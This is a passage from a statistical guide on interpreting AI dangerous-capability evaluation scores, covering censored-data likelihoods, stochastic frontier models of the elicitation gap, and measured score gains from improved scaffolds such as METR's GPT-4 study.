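A safe model can fail even a test of the right size. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the 1% threshold, the chance of seeing no successes in 299 trials is only 22%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive the power of these tests and report that several widely cited evaluations were too small to support their negative findings. They also give a sequential version, in which the evaluator checks the results as they come in and can stop early. This version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Testing many capabilities at once requires more trials for each. With ten capabilities and the simplest correction, each one has to pass at the 0.5% level, which takes 528 trials for a threshold of 1%.

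All of this concerns the success rate of the tested set-up, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much the choice of set-up matters. If none of 520 fixed prompts elicits harm, the odds that the harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% are multiplied by 0.77, a small change. If a hypothetical red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 fixed prompts, all without harm, to reduce the odds on the higher harm rate by the same factor. But a campaign that succeeds equally often against dangerous and safe models provides no evidence when it fails.

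Kaur also considers the broader claim that a model cannot produce a harmful output under any elicitation. For rare harms, a clean result provides almost no evidence for that claim, however many trials are run. In the likelihood, a zero score from a weak set-up is a lower bound that excludes no value of θ, so its term is 1. The score can limit θ only when combined with an assumption about the size of the gap. Extending any result to tasks outside the test requires further assumptions. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, studies when tests on part of a family of tasks can support a guarantee about the whole family.

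### Lower bounds alone give no finite estimate

Suppose every score in the data is right-censored, and the analyst wants to estimate the average latent capability μ by maximum likelihood, that is, by choosing the value that makes the data most probable. The likelihood is

L(μ) = ∏ Φ((μ − sᵢ)/σ),

since 1 − Φ(z) = Φ(−z). For any fixed σ, each factor increases with μ, so the product does too. Whatever value of μ the analyst proposes, a larger one has a higher likelihood. As μ goes to infinity, every factor approaches 1 and so does the product, but it never gets there. There is therefore no finite maximum, and more right-censored scores cannot create one.

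The table shows this for three invented models with right-censored scores of −0.85, −0.20 and +0.30 (about 30%, 45% and 57%), with σ set to 1. The last column adds a fourth model with a near-exact score of +0.50, or 62%.

| μ | Three right-censored scores | With one near-exact score added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.649 | 0.229 |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.122 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |

With the near-exact score, the likelihood peaks at about μ = 1.1 and then falls, because a fully elicited score of 62% would be very unlikely if the average were 98%. One near-exact score is enough to estimate μ when σ is known. Estimating σ too requires at least two different near-exact scores. If there is only one and it lies above all the lower bounds, the likelihood grows without limit as the curve narrows to a spike at that score. A left-censored or interval-censored score can also stop the estimate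 of μ from rising without limit, since each contains an upper bound.

Software may not make the problem obvious. Amemiya reports a proof by Olsen that standard algorithms always converge to the maximum of the Tobit likelihood, but there is no maximum when every score is right-censored. A program will keep increasing μ until its stopping rule ends the search, and may report the last value as an estimate. The usual warning sign is a very large estimate with a very large standard error.

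Barnett and Thiergart argue similarly, without the mathematics, that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability. A Bayesian analyst can still get a finite estimate of μ, but only the prior can constrain it from above. A flat prior, which gives every value of μ the same weight, fails because the posterior would have infinite area and could not be rescaled to have an area of one. A normal prior works because it falls towards zero faster than the likelihood can rise. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the shape of the prior at high values of μ.

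### The running example

In the running example, the level of concern is a success rate of 50%, so the threshold is c = 0 on the log-odds scale. The analyst's prior for θ is normal with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1, which gives a probability of 0.309 that θ exceeds the threshold.

Now the score arrives: 60 of 200, or −0.847. If the analyst codes it as right-censored and sets sampling error aside, every value of θ below −0.847 becomes impossible. The values above it keep their relative probabilities, and the analyst rescales them to sum to one:

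P(θ > 0 given θ ≥ −0.847) = 0.309/0.636 = 0.485.

A low score of 30% has raised the probability of danger from 31% to almost 49%, which is correct given the assumptions. The analyst already thought the model was probably weak, and the score ruled out the weakest possibilities without counting against the strongest. The relative probabilities of the remaining values did not change, so θ is still 4.6 times as likely to exceed 0 as to exceed 1, as it was under the prior.

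| Treatment of the score | Prior mean | P(θ > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | −0.5 | 0.309 |
| Exact | −0.5 | practically 0 |
| Lower bound | −0.5 | 0.485 |
| Lower bound, with an upper bound of 1 | −0.5 | 0.425 |
| Lower bound | +0.5 | 0.76 |

An upper bound of 1, which might come from a left-censored score on another test, corresponds to a success rate of 73%. Adding this bound lowers the probability to 0.242/0.569 = 0.425. Raising the prior mean by one unit has a much larger effect, and two reasonable experts could easily choose prior means that far apart for a new model.

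If the analyst treats the 30% score as a measurement, the threshold is 5.5 standard errors away. Combining the score with the prior and allowing for sampling error then gives a probability of about 2 in 100 million. Treating the score as a lower bound raises the probability to roughly even odds. Sampling error matters far less, since including it in the right-censored calculation only changes the probability from 0.485 to 0.486.

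### Fitting the model by data augmentation

With one score and a fixed prior, the analyst can do the calculation by hand. With dozens of scores and unknown values of μ and σ, it needs a computer. In 1992 Chib showed that a simple Bayesian procedure can fit the Tobit model by data augmentation, which means filling in the censored values at random again and again. Waisman (2024), in *Bayesian estimation of finite mixtures of Tobit models*, sets it out for data in which every observation can have its own lower and upper limit. Applied to capability scores, the steps are:

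1. Choose starting values for σ and for the regression coefficients that determine each μᵢ.
2. For each right-censored score, draw a random value of θᵢ from the normal distribution with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σ, restricted to values above sᵢ. For a left-censored score, draw from below the limit, and for an interval, from between the two limits.
3. Treat these draws as if they were measurements. The problem is now an ordinary regression, so draw new coefficients and a new σ from the usual posterior distributions.
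4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times and discard the early rounds, which still depend on the starting values.

The remaining draws describe the posterior. To include sampling error, the analyst adds a step that draws the true success rate of each tested set-up. In the running example, with μ and σ fixed at −0.5 and 1, the draws of θ average 0.09, which corresponds to a success rate of 52%.

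Filling in each censored score once, with its expected value, would be simpler but would make the models look more alike than they are. The EM algorithm, a non-Bayesian relative of Chib's method that Amemiya describes, does fill in expected values, but at each round it also adds the variance of the missing values back into the estimate of σ². The random draws in data augmentation have the same effect.

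In his simulations, Waisman gave the algorithm 5,000 observations at a time, enough for the data to outweigh most priors. A set of capability scores may contain only a few dozen, most of them right-censored, so it is worth rerunning the fit with several priors. Data augmentation doesn't solve the problem of the missing maximum either. If all the scores are right-censored and the prior on μ is flat, each round of draws raises μ, the higher μ raises the next round of draws, and the chain never converges.

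### When the errors are not normal

In ordinary regression, least squares still converges on the right coefficients if the errors are not normal or some observations are noisier than others. Amemiya explains that the Tobit estimate generally does not. This is because a censored observation enters the likelihood through a tail probability, which the analyst calculates from the assumed error distribution. If that distribution is wrong, more data will not correct the estimate.

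Assuming that all observations are equally noisy can cause very large errors. Amemiya describes a calculation by Hurd in which the true mean is −1, and the standard deviation is 0.5 for half the observations and 1 for the other half. An analyst who assumes a single standard deviation gets an estimate that converges to −121. Hurd's data were truncated, so the analyst did not know how many observations were missing, and the error should be smaller with censored data. But unequal noise is normal in AI evaluations, where one test has 12 tasks and another has 500. Giving each score its own SE accounts for the differences in noise that come from sampling, but some families of models may still be harder to predict than others.

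Assuming the wrong shape for the distribution can also reverse a conclusion. Waisman reanalysed data from a study of a job-training programme, in which many participants had no earnings. The standard Tobit model implied that the training lowered earnings. When he replaced the single normal distribution with a mixture of several, the estimated effect became positive.

In the running example, the shape of the prior matters most for high thresholds. Replacing the normal prior with a logistic distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation but fatter tails lowers the probability that θ exceeds 0 from 48.5% to 44.1%. It raises the probability that θ exceeds 2, which corresponds to a success rate of 88%, from 1.0% to 1.6%. Scores right-censored at 30% cannot show which distribution is better.

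Economists have developed estimators that rely less on the assumed shape of the error distribution. Powell, in *Symmetrically Trimmed Least Squares Estimation for Tobit Models*, offers one that works for a wide class of distributions, even when the noise varies across observations in an unknown way. Amemiya describes another of Powell's estimators, based on the median. The intuition is that censoring the bottom third of a sample leaves the median unchanged. But if most of the scores are right-censored at low values, the median is hidden, so this estimator would be little help here.

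An analyst can test the normal model. *A multiplier bootstrap score test for Tobit specification* gives each censored observation the average error the model implies for it, then checks whether the errors drift away from zero as the prediction rises. Passing the test is only weak evidence for the model, because the test cannot detect a flaw in the model that is unrelated to the prediction. A capability data set also contains far fewer observations than economists usually have, so the test is likely to detect only large failures.

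### When the bound depends on the capability

The tail-probability terms also require non-informative censoring, which means that, given the known facts about a model, the position of its bound provides no information about θ except that θ is at least that high. The same issue arises when patients drop out of a medical study. If a patient leaves for a new job, researchers learn only that he survived until then, but a patient who leaves because she feels worse is probably closer to death than the others, and treating her as a typical survivor makes the treatment look better than it is.

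Unequal elicitation effort violates the assumption if the effort depends on how capable the model seems. Suppose an agency spends three months on any model that does well on the first day, and a single afternoon on the rest. Its right-censored scores will come mostly from weak models, but the likelihood treats each one as typical of models above its bound, so the estimates for them are too high. If developers instead rush their strongest models to release after a week of testing, those models lie much further above their bounds than the likelihood implies, and the analyst underestimates them.

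The tests themselves can have the same effect. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models a series of tests for increasingly dangerous abilities. In one scenario, the chance of detection drops to 0.1 above a certain level, perhaps because evaluators lack the resources to build harder tests. Above that level, the lower-bound estimate falls further behind the system's true capability.

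The simplest remedy is to record the effort (tokens, staff time, any fine-tuning) and include it as a predictor of μᵢ. The coefficient on effort then partly reflects how evaluators chose which models to work on, so it does not estimate what more effort would achieve. The remedy works only if the records include the reasons evaluators worked harder on some models. If they followed a hunch that they never wrote down, the bias remains.

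Economists handle hidden reasons of this kind with a model that Amemiya calls the Type 2 Tobit. One equation describes whether the researcher sees an amount, another describes the amount itself, and the errors in the two can be correlated. One of Amemiya's examples is a study of American foreign aid by Dudley and Montmarquette, who assumed that the decision to give a country aid was independent of how much it would get. Amemiya considers that assumption unrealistic. For AI scores, the first equation would describe whether evaluators elicited the model thoroughly, and the second would describe θ. The analyst would have to add the lower bounds, because the Type 2 model uses no information about the amounts that the researcher does not see. With only a few near-exact scores, the analyst could learn little about the correlation from the data, so it would be better to try several values for it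 and see how much the results change.

Even equal effort does not fully solve the problem, because the bound s = θ − g still depends on the capability θ. To use the tail probability, the analyst has to assume that a score of 30% is equally likely for every model with a latent capability above 30%, whether it is 35% or 95%. That might be nearly true if a token limit stopped every run at the same point. But a model capable of 95% would usually have scored more than 30% even with poor prompts. On the log-odds scale, the assumption makes a gap of 3.8 as likely as a gap of 0.2.

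If small gaps are more common than large ones, values of θ just above the score deserve more weight than values far above it. If we keep the same prior for θ and ignore sampling error, the probability that the model in the running example has passed the threshold must be lower than 0.485, but it is still higher than the near-zero probability we get by treating the score as exact. Its value within that range depends on the distribution of gap sizes.

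## Modelling the elicitation gap as a one-sided error

Instead of coding a low score as a bound, an analyst can keep it as an ordinary observation and give the elicitation gap its own probability distribution. The model is

s = θ − g + ε,

where the sampling noise ε can push the score either way and the gap g can only pull it down. Economists have fitted models of this form since the 1970s, to data on farms, factories and power stations.

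### Firms below a frontier

A production function gives the most output a firm could get from its labour, machinery and other inputs. Most firms produce less than this, so economists must estimate the maximum, or frontier, from firms that fall short of it. One early method fitted a curve that no firm was allowed to exceed, so a single extreme observation could move the whole curve. A later version let a fixed share of firms lie above the curve, but economists had no principled way to choose that share.

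Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977), in *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*, solved this by giving each firm two errors:

output = frontier + v − u.

The model, which became known as stochastic frontier analysis, has two error terms. The first, v, is normally distributed and covers luck, weather and measurement error. The second, u, is never negative and covers whatever the firm could have done better. A crop lost to drought counts as bad luck in this model, but would have been counted as inefficiency under older methods.

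For AI scores, the elicitation gap takes the place of the firm's inefficiency. The other error, which economists call v, has to be split in two because it combines real differences between firms' frontiers with measurement error. Either can raise an AI model's score above what its release date would predict, but only a real difference in capability makes the model more dangerous. *Robust Nonparametric Stochastic Frontier Analysis* (Zheng, Worku and colleagues, 2024) makes this split for health statistics, using an equation with a sampling error of known size for each observation, a random effect of unknown size and a one-sided shortfall. An analyst can use the same equation for capability scores, with each test's standard error as the size of its sampling error.

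Zheng and colleagues also warn that a few outliers can disrupt the entire frontier, and they add a step to remove them. A contaminated benchmark score would be an especially harmful outlier because it is too high and raises the estimated frontier.

### When the gap can be negative

Let A be the set of elicitation set-ups within the actor's reach, and let t(a) be the AI model's true success rate under set-up a, in log-odds. Then

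θ = the largest t(a) for any a in A, and g = θ − t(a₀),

where a₀ is the set-up that the evaluators used. If a₀ belongs to A, the largest value is at least t(a₀), so g cannot be negative. If a₀ lies outside A, nothing guarantees this. Under Jo and Wilson's definition of capability as an average, the gap can also be negative and needs an ordinary two-sided error.

The maximum is over true success rates, and the highest measured score tends to overestimate it. Suppose five set-ups all have a true success rate of 30% and the evaluators test each on a separate set of 200 tasks. The highest of the five scores will average about 34%. *The Capability Frontier* (2026), which works out the best accuracy that 21 language models could achieve together if an oracle chose between them, has to correct for the same bias.

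### Censoring as a flat prior on the gap

The one-sided model contains pure censoring as a special case. For given values of θ and g, the probability density of the score is

(1/SE) φ((s − θ + g)/SE).

The analyst does not know g and has to average over its possible values. If every gap from zero to infinity gets the same weight, the result is

∫₀^∞ (1/SE) φ((s − θ + g)/SE) dg = 1 − Φ((s − θ)/SE).

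Substituting z = (s − θ + g)/SE turns the integral into the area under the standard bell curve above (s − θ)/SE. That area is the probability that θ + ε is at least s, which is the right-censored term for a given θ. Averaging it over the normal prior for θ gives the Tobit term with sampling error.

Pure censoring therefore assumes that all gap sizes are equally plausible. No probability distribution can be flat out to infinity, because the total area under it would be infinite. The calculation still works because the prior on θ keeps the area under the posterior finite.

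A flat prior that stops at a largest gap G gives the interval-censored term instead, with limits at s and s + G. In the running example, then, the upper bound of 1 that lowered the probability to 0.425 was equivalent to ruling out gaps above 1.85.

The same assumption appears in the manual for Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics. The page *Truncated or Censored Data* shows how to declare each censored value as an unknown with a lower limit. The code has no term for how far above the limit the value lies, so all distances start out equally plausible. An analyst can replace pure censoring with a gap prior by adding that term.

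### The exponential gap

The simplest gap prior is the exponential distribution, with density λe^(−λg) and mean 1/λ. Small gaps are the most likely, and each further unit of gap reduces the density by the same factor. The distribution is also memoryless, so if a better scaffold shows that the gap is at least 0.3, the expected remainder is still 1/λ.

Let the prior for θ be normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, which are −0.5 and 1 in the running example. Ignoring sampling noise, g = θ − s, so the posterior is proportional to

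exp(−(θ − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−λ(θ − s)) for θ ≥ s, and zero below s.

Completing the square in the exponent turns the product into a single normal curve. Its standard deviation is still τ, but its mean has moved down to m − λτ², and it is cut off below at s. The probability that the AI model has passed a threshold c above the score is

P(θ > c) = [1 − Φ((c − m + λτ²)/τ)] / [1 − Φ((s − m + λτ²)/τ)].

Suppose the mean gap is 0.5, so λ = 2. The curve's mean is then −2.5, and with s = −0.847 and c = 0 the formula gives 0.0062/0.0492, or 0.126, compared with 0.485 under pure censoring.

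Pure censoring raised the probability above its prior value of 0.309 by ruling out low values of θ. With a mean gap of 0.5, a score of 30% instead lowers the probability below the prior. The score is now also evidence against high values of θ, because a very capable AI model would rarely do so badly. The two effects cancel at a mean gap of about 1.3. As the mean gap grows beyond that, the probability climbs towards 0.485.

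Part of the fall to 0.126 comes from the prior on θ. With a flat prior on θ, only the gap distribution matters, and the AI model has passed the threshold if the gap exceeds 0.847. The probability of that is e^(−2 × 0.847), or 0.184. The normal prior lowers this further because it is centred below the threshold.

Sampling noise matters more here than under censoring. Including it raises the result from 0.126 to 0.134, because a set-up that normally scores higher than the measured 30% might have scored that low by chance.

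Economists faced the same problem when estimating the inefficiency of a single firm. *On the Estimation of Technical Inefficiency in the Stochastic Frontier Production Function* (Jondrow, Lovell and colleagues, 1982) derives the distribution of a firm's inefficiency, u, given its total error. If inefficiency is exponentially distributed, the result is a normal curve cut off at zero, which in the notation used here is the same posterior as above. In the running example, the expected gap after seeing the score is 0.42, so the best single estimate of θ is −0.43, or a success rate of 39%.

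Jondrow and colleagues applied their method, assuming half-normal inefficiency, to 111 American power plants. The least efficient plant had an estimated shortfall of 0.37 in log output, with a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.47. They point out that such intervals do not shrink to zero width as the sample grows. Data on more plants would give a more precise estimate of how shortfalls vary across the industry, but each plant's output would still reflect both luck and inefficiency. Likewise, scores from hundreds of other AI models could improve the gap prior but could not determine the gap of the model under test.

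### Half-normal and lognormal gaps

Aigner and colleagues concentrated on the half-normal distribution, the right half of a bell curve centred at zero. Like the exponential, it makes small gaps the most likely, but its tail falls much faster. The lognormal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is normal, suits an analyst who thinks some shortfall is almost inevitable. Its density is zero at g = 0, rises to a peak and then falls slowly. Zheng and colleagues do not include it in their list of shapes for the frontier literature.

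The table compares the three in the running example. Each has a mean gap of 0.5, and the lognormal and exponential both have a standard deviation of 0.5. All the figures exclude sampling noise.

| Gap prior | Most likely gap | Chance of a gap above 3 | P(θ > 0), flat prior on θ | P(θ > 0), normal prior on θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0 | 0.25% | 0.184 | 0.126 |
| Half-normal | 0 | 0.0002% | 0.176 | 0.138 |
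| Lognormal | 0.18 | 0.5% | 0.147 | 0.098 |
| Flat (pure censoring) | none | undefined | undefined | 0.485 |

At this threshold, choosing among the three shapes changes the answer by at most four percentage points, much less than replacing pure censoring with any of them does. The thickness of the tail matters more at thresholds far above the score. The exponential and half-normal have exact formulas, but the lognormal requires numerical integration.

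A data set could in principle show which shape fits best. van den Broeck, Koop and colleagues (1992) introduced the Bayesian form of the method in *Stochastic Frontier Models* and tried this with costs from 123 American electricity companies. They compared the exponential with two gamma distributions, which peak above zero. With a vague prior on the typical inefficiency, the exponential was the most probable, at 45%. They then used an informative prior, centred on a typical efficiency of 87.5%, and added two more candidates, after which one of the gamma distributions had a probability of 91% and the exponential had 1%. The typical efficiency changed much less, from 94% under the exponential to about 91% under the favoured gamma.

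Griffin and Steel, in *Bayesian Stochastic Frontier Analysis Using WinBUGS*, reanalysed the same companies and found that the preferred shape for the inefficiency distribution also depends on the noise. The exponential, half-normal and gamma fitted almost equally well with normal noise, but the half-normal was clearly best with fatter-tailed noise. An analyst can try another shape in Griffin and Steel's code by changing the line that sets the inefficiency distribution and the priors on its parameters.

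An analyst who does not want to choose one shape can average the results across shapes, weighting each by its posterior probability, as van den Broeck and colleagues do. *Stochastic Frontier Analysis with Generalized Errors* (2020) extends the averaging to many combinations of noise and gap distributions. In *Stochastic Frontier Meets Breakdown Frontier*, Acerenza and Rosas (2026) fit a standard model, then calculate how far the true noise and inefficiency distributions could depart from the assumed ones before the data would no longer support a given conclusion. The more error they allow in one distribution, the less they can allow in the other.

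### What one score per model can reveal

With one score for each AI model, only skewness distinguishes elicitation gaps from noise. Noise scatters scores evenly around their predicted values, and gaps lengthen the lower tail. Schmidt and Sickles (1984), in *Production Frontiers and Panel Data*, note that not everyone accepts skewness as evidence of inefficiency. Capability itself might be skewed, for instance if a few developers release much weaker models than the rest.

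The skewness is also hard to detect. In the running example, the standard deviation is 1 for θ and 0.5 for the exponential gap, so most of the spread in scores comes from real differences in capability, and the scores' skewness is only −0.17. The standard error of skewness in a sample of n is about √(6/n), so it would take nearly 800 AI models for the skewness to be two standard errors from zero.

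Aigner and colleagues found this difficulty in simulations. In one case, with samples of 100 and noise somewhat larger than the shortfall, the true frontier was 1.0 but the average estimate was 0.62. The method counted much of the shortfall as noise and therefore placed the frontier too low. With AI scores, the same error would understate latent capability.

When Aigner and colleagues fitted their model to real data, the estimated shortfall was close to zero. It made up less than half a percent of the error variance for the metals industry in 28 states, and about half a percent for agriculture in 48. They read this as a sign of high efficiency, but wondered whether it would hold for individual establishments as well as state averages. Given their simulation results, the method may also have missed real inefficiency. An analyst who fits the model to a few dozen AI scores and finds a gap near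 zero should likewise suspect that the method has missed a real one.

An analyst cannot detect a gap that all the AI models share. If every latent capability were one unit higher and every evaluation fell short by one more unit, the scores would be the same. The exponential and half-normal distributions avoid this ambiguity by assuming that gaps near zero are common, so some of the models must be close to full elicitation, but the scores can't confirm that assumption.

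### Testing one model in several ways

Schmidt and Sickles recommend observing each firm many times. A firm that falls short every year is probably inefficient, since luck would vary. The economist therefore no longer has to rely on skewness to distinguish inefficiency from luck. They also treat the best firm in the sample as fully efficient, which is reasonable if there are many firms and some are close to the frontier.

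For an AI model, repeating the same test reduces the noise but leaves the gap where it was. Changing the elicitation is more informative. If the evaluators test one AI model under two set-ups, the difference between the scores is

s₁ − s₂ = g₂ − g₁ + (ε₁ − ε₂).

Subtracting one set-up's score from another's for the same AI model cancels out the latent capability, so the difference directly measures how much the elicitation gap varies between the set-ups. Across many AI models, such differences can show how much a better scaffold or a larger token limit usually adds. They do not measure any part of the gap that both set-ups share.

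Schmidt and Sickles give a result for the gap that remains in the best of N attempts. If the N gaps are independent and exponential with the same mean, the smallest is also exponential, with a mean N times smaller. With five independent elicitations and a mean gap of 0.5, the best would have an average gap of 0.1. But elicitations by one team are rarely independent, because the team brings the same habits and blind spots to each.

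The next table adds a second elicitation to the running example. The gap for each set-up follows an exponential distribution with mean 0.5, and there is no sampling noise.

| Scores | P(θ > 0), pure censoring | P(θ > 0), independent exponential gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.485 | 0.126 |
| 30% and 30% | 0.485 | 0.026 |
| 30% and 45% | 0.807 | 0.397 |

Under pure censoring, only the highest score counts, so a second failure to get past 30% changes nothing. Under the gap model, each failure is evidence that the AI model's true capability is not far above 30%. The figure of 0.026 holds only if the two set-ups have independent gaps. If their gaps are identical, for example because both use the same faulty tool, the second score adds no information and the probability stays at 0.126. Real cases will usually lie between independent and identical gaps. An analyst can allow for this by giving each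 AI model one gap shared across set-ups plus a separate gap for each set-up.

### Choosing between the two models

The gap model is better when the analyst has evidence about gap sizes, such as measured improvements from better elicitation of similar AI models, or when the evaluators have tried several set-ups. It can also use records of the evaluators' effort. Just as economists often let expected inefficiency depend on facts about the firm, an analyst can let the mean gap shrink as the token limit or staff time increases. The same score then limits θ more tightly when the evaluators worked harder, which pure censoring does not allow.

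A prior on the gap also gives the likelihood a finite maximum. When scores of −0.85, −0.20 and +0.30 were all right-censored, they gave no finite estimate of the average capability. If the gap is exponentially distributed with mean 0.5 and σ = 1, the maximum-likelihood estimate is 0.19, or a success rate of 55%. This is close to the average score plus the assumed mean gap, so most of the difference between the scores and the estimate comes from the prior. An analyst who assumed larger gaps would get a higher estimate from the same scores, and the scores alone could not be used to tell which assumption was right.

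Pure censoring is better when the analyst knows almost nothing about the gap and wants a cautious figure. If smaller gaps are always at least as likely as larger ones, and the prior on θ is fixed, no gap prior gives a higher probability of danger than the flat one. In the running example, that upper limit is 0.485. If even this figure would not change the decision, the analyst does not need to estimate the gap.

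This guarantee fails when large gaps are more likely than small ones. Suppose the evaluators tested the AI model without any tools, and past experience shows that tools always add at least one unit to the score. The latent capability is then at least 0.15, which is above the threshold, yet pure censoring still gives a probability of only 0.485 that it exceeds the threshold. The flat prior puts weight on gaps below one, which the analyst already knows to be impossible, so a better prior would start at one.

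A score at the test's ceiling needs both a gap prior and a censored likelihood, because the gap prior accounts only for capability missed through poor elicitation, not for capability above the ceiling. If the test cannot measure anything above a level C, the likelihood term for such a score is the probability that θ − g + ε is at least C. The analyst calculates this probability using the chosen gap prior, and the resulting estimate of θ is higher than it would be with no gap.

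## Collecting measured gains from better elicitation

The mean gap of 0.5 in the running example was invented. To replace it with a realistic figure, an analyst needs to know how much better elicitation has raised scores in the past. Few of the many published comparisons follow one model from its score at release to a better score later. Most compare several set-ups side by side, and some of the most quoted figures compare different models.

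### The inclusion rule

Two scores are evidence about the elicitation gap only if they come from the same model weights and the same tasks, and the source describes how each was elicited. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the analyst has to check the exact version. The description matters because the higher score may have depended on help the actor would not have, such as feedback on each answer.

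Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the rule excludes it. If the reference actor could fine-tune the model, the analyst can keep a separate list of cases in which somebody fine-tuned the released weights within the actor's budget.

Whether a pair qualifies must not depend on its result. The data should include new scaffolds that left the score unchanged or lowered it, as well as those that doubled it.

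When better elicitation raises a score, the elicitation gap shrinks by the same amount, apart from sampling noise. If the actor could use the improved set-up, the remaining gap cannot be negative, so the original gap is at least as large as the measured gain. The gain is therefore a right-censored measurement of the original gap, just as a score is a right-censored measurement of capability.

Measuring a post-release gain also requires a lower score that reflects how people tested the model around its release, and a higher score from elicitation that was developed, or first applied to that model, afterwards. Score differences between scaffolds in one study show how much the choice of scaffold mattered at the time. They overstate the likely post-release gain if no competent evaluator would have used the worst scaffold, and understate it if people later develop a better scaffold than any in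 the study.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques that improve a model after its main training run. The techniques had raised scores on different benchmarks, so Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into a common unit, the **compute-equivalent gain**. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the training computation to get the same improvement without the technique. The calculation has four steps:

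1. Measure the performance of a model trained with computation C, without the technique.
2. Measure its performance with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the technique would need to match the improved performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, Toolformer is a fairly small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It did better than GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain is more than 20. Davidson and colleagues could not say how much more, because they relied on published results and had none for a model that performed exactly as well as Toolformer. Many of their other figures are lower bounds for the same reason.

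| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Changes the model's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | Yes |
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one language benchmark; about 2 on two others | No |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | No |
| LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible actions | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | No |
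| A trained verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | No, but the verifier is a fine-tuned copy |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science benchmarks; more than 67 on mathematics | Yes |
| InstructGPT, fine-tuned with human feedback | More than 3,900 on following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | Yes |

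Most of the techniques in the survey had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The figures come mainly from papers that introduced the techniques, and Davidson and colleagues warn that the benchmarks may exaggerate the benefits. They add that the gain can be high simply because extra training barely improves benchmark performance. A trend line they fitted to one set of mathematics results gave a gain of 1.2 million, and they describe some of these estimates as implausibly high.

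An analyst cannot put a compute-equivalent gain directly into a gap prior, because the prior is on the log-odds scale and the conversion differs between benchmarks. In one of the survey's cases, a better method of training a verifier raised accuracy on mathematics problems by about 8 points. In the same test, 200 times as much training computation had raised accuracy by 20 points, from 52% to 72%, so the compute-equivalent gain was 200^(8/20), or about 8. A rise from 52% to 60% is a log-odds gain of 0.33. In another case, LATS scored 71% on a question-answering benchmark where ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again, scored 32%. The compute-equivalent gain was about 400, though Davidson and colleagues consider that figure very uncertain, and the log-odds gain was 1.65. The compute-equivalent gain was therefore about 50 times as large as in the first case,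 but the log-odds gain was only five times as large. The analyst should instead calculate the log-odds gain from the two scores for the same model in the original papers.

Gains from separate techniques do not simply add up either. AlphaCode's developers added six techniques to the programming model one after another, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the additions slightly lowered the score. Davidson and colleagues leave open how much such techniques could improve performance when combined.

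### GPT-4 with better scaffolds

In March 2024, METR published a study of how much capability "modest additional efforts" could add to GPT-4. The study used 195 tasks, including building a simple web server, repairing faulty servers and answering difficult science questions. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had levelled off.

METR first tested the base version of GPT-4, which was trained only to predict text. In a simple scaffold, it solved 5% of the tasks (±2 points). The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after more training, solved 30% (±6) in the same scaffold. METR then improved the scaffold around that version, first adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the final set-up, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a copy fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings chose among them. The score rose to 38% (±6).

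OpenAI's training produced the larger rise, 2.10 on the log-odds scale, but it does not meet the inclusion rule because it changed the weights. It was not a post-release gain either, since OpenAI did at least part of the training before releasing GPT-4. The 5% may also be too low, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model.

The rise from 30% to 38% does meet the rule, and it is close to a true post-release gain because METR's scaffolds roughly followed its own progress over the previous year. The gain is 0.36 in log-odds and is not statistically significant. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the 95% interval would run from about zero to 0.7, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to about twice the estimate.

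METR lists several possible biases. It chose tasks whose difficulty suited these models, which may exaggerate the differences between set-ups. On the other hand, it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, and it left out obvious techniques such as training the model on human demonstrations. The tasks were also not mainly tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI may have put less effort into those abilities, which would leave more for others to elicit.

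The measured gain also depends on the starting scaffold. METR ran two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than METR's own simplest scaffold with the same model. An evaluator who had started from either would have measured a larger gain, even with the same final score.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) report a much larger difference in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They ran 17 models in a deliberately simple scaffold with two command shells and a file editor. The scaffold allowed 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run, and deleted the oldest messages when the context window was full. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems that OpenAI later audited. The best public scaffold for the same model had reached 62.2%, a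 log-odds difference of 1.21.

Pimpale and colleagues explain that the best scaffolds usually allow more computation and build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug and for writing tests. Some of that advantage would disappear on other programming work. The 62.2% is also the best of many public attempts, while the 33% comes from one team's uniform set-up. The higher score came first, in 2024, so the gap reflects a difference between set-ups rather than a rise over time. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the later one was better at programming. Unless both scores come from the same version, new weights account for part of the difference.

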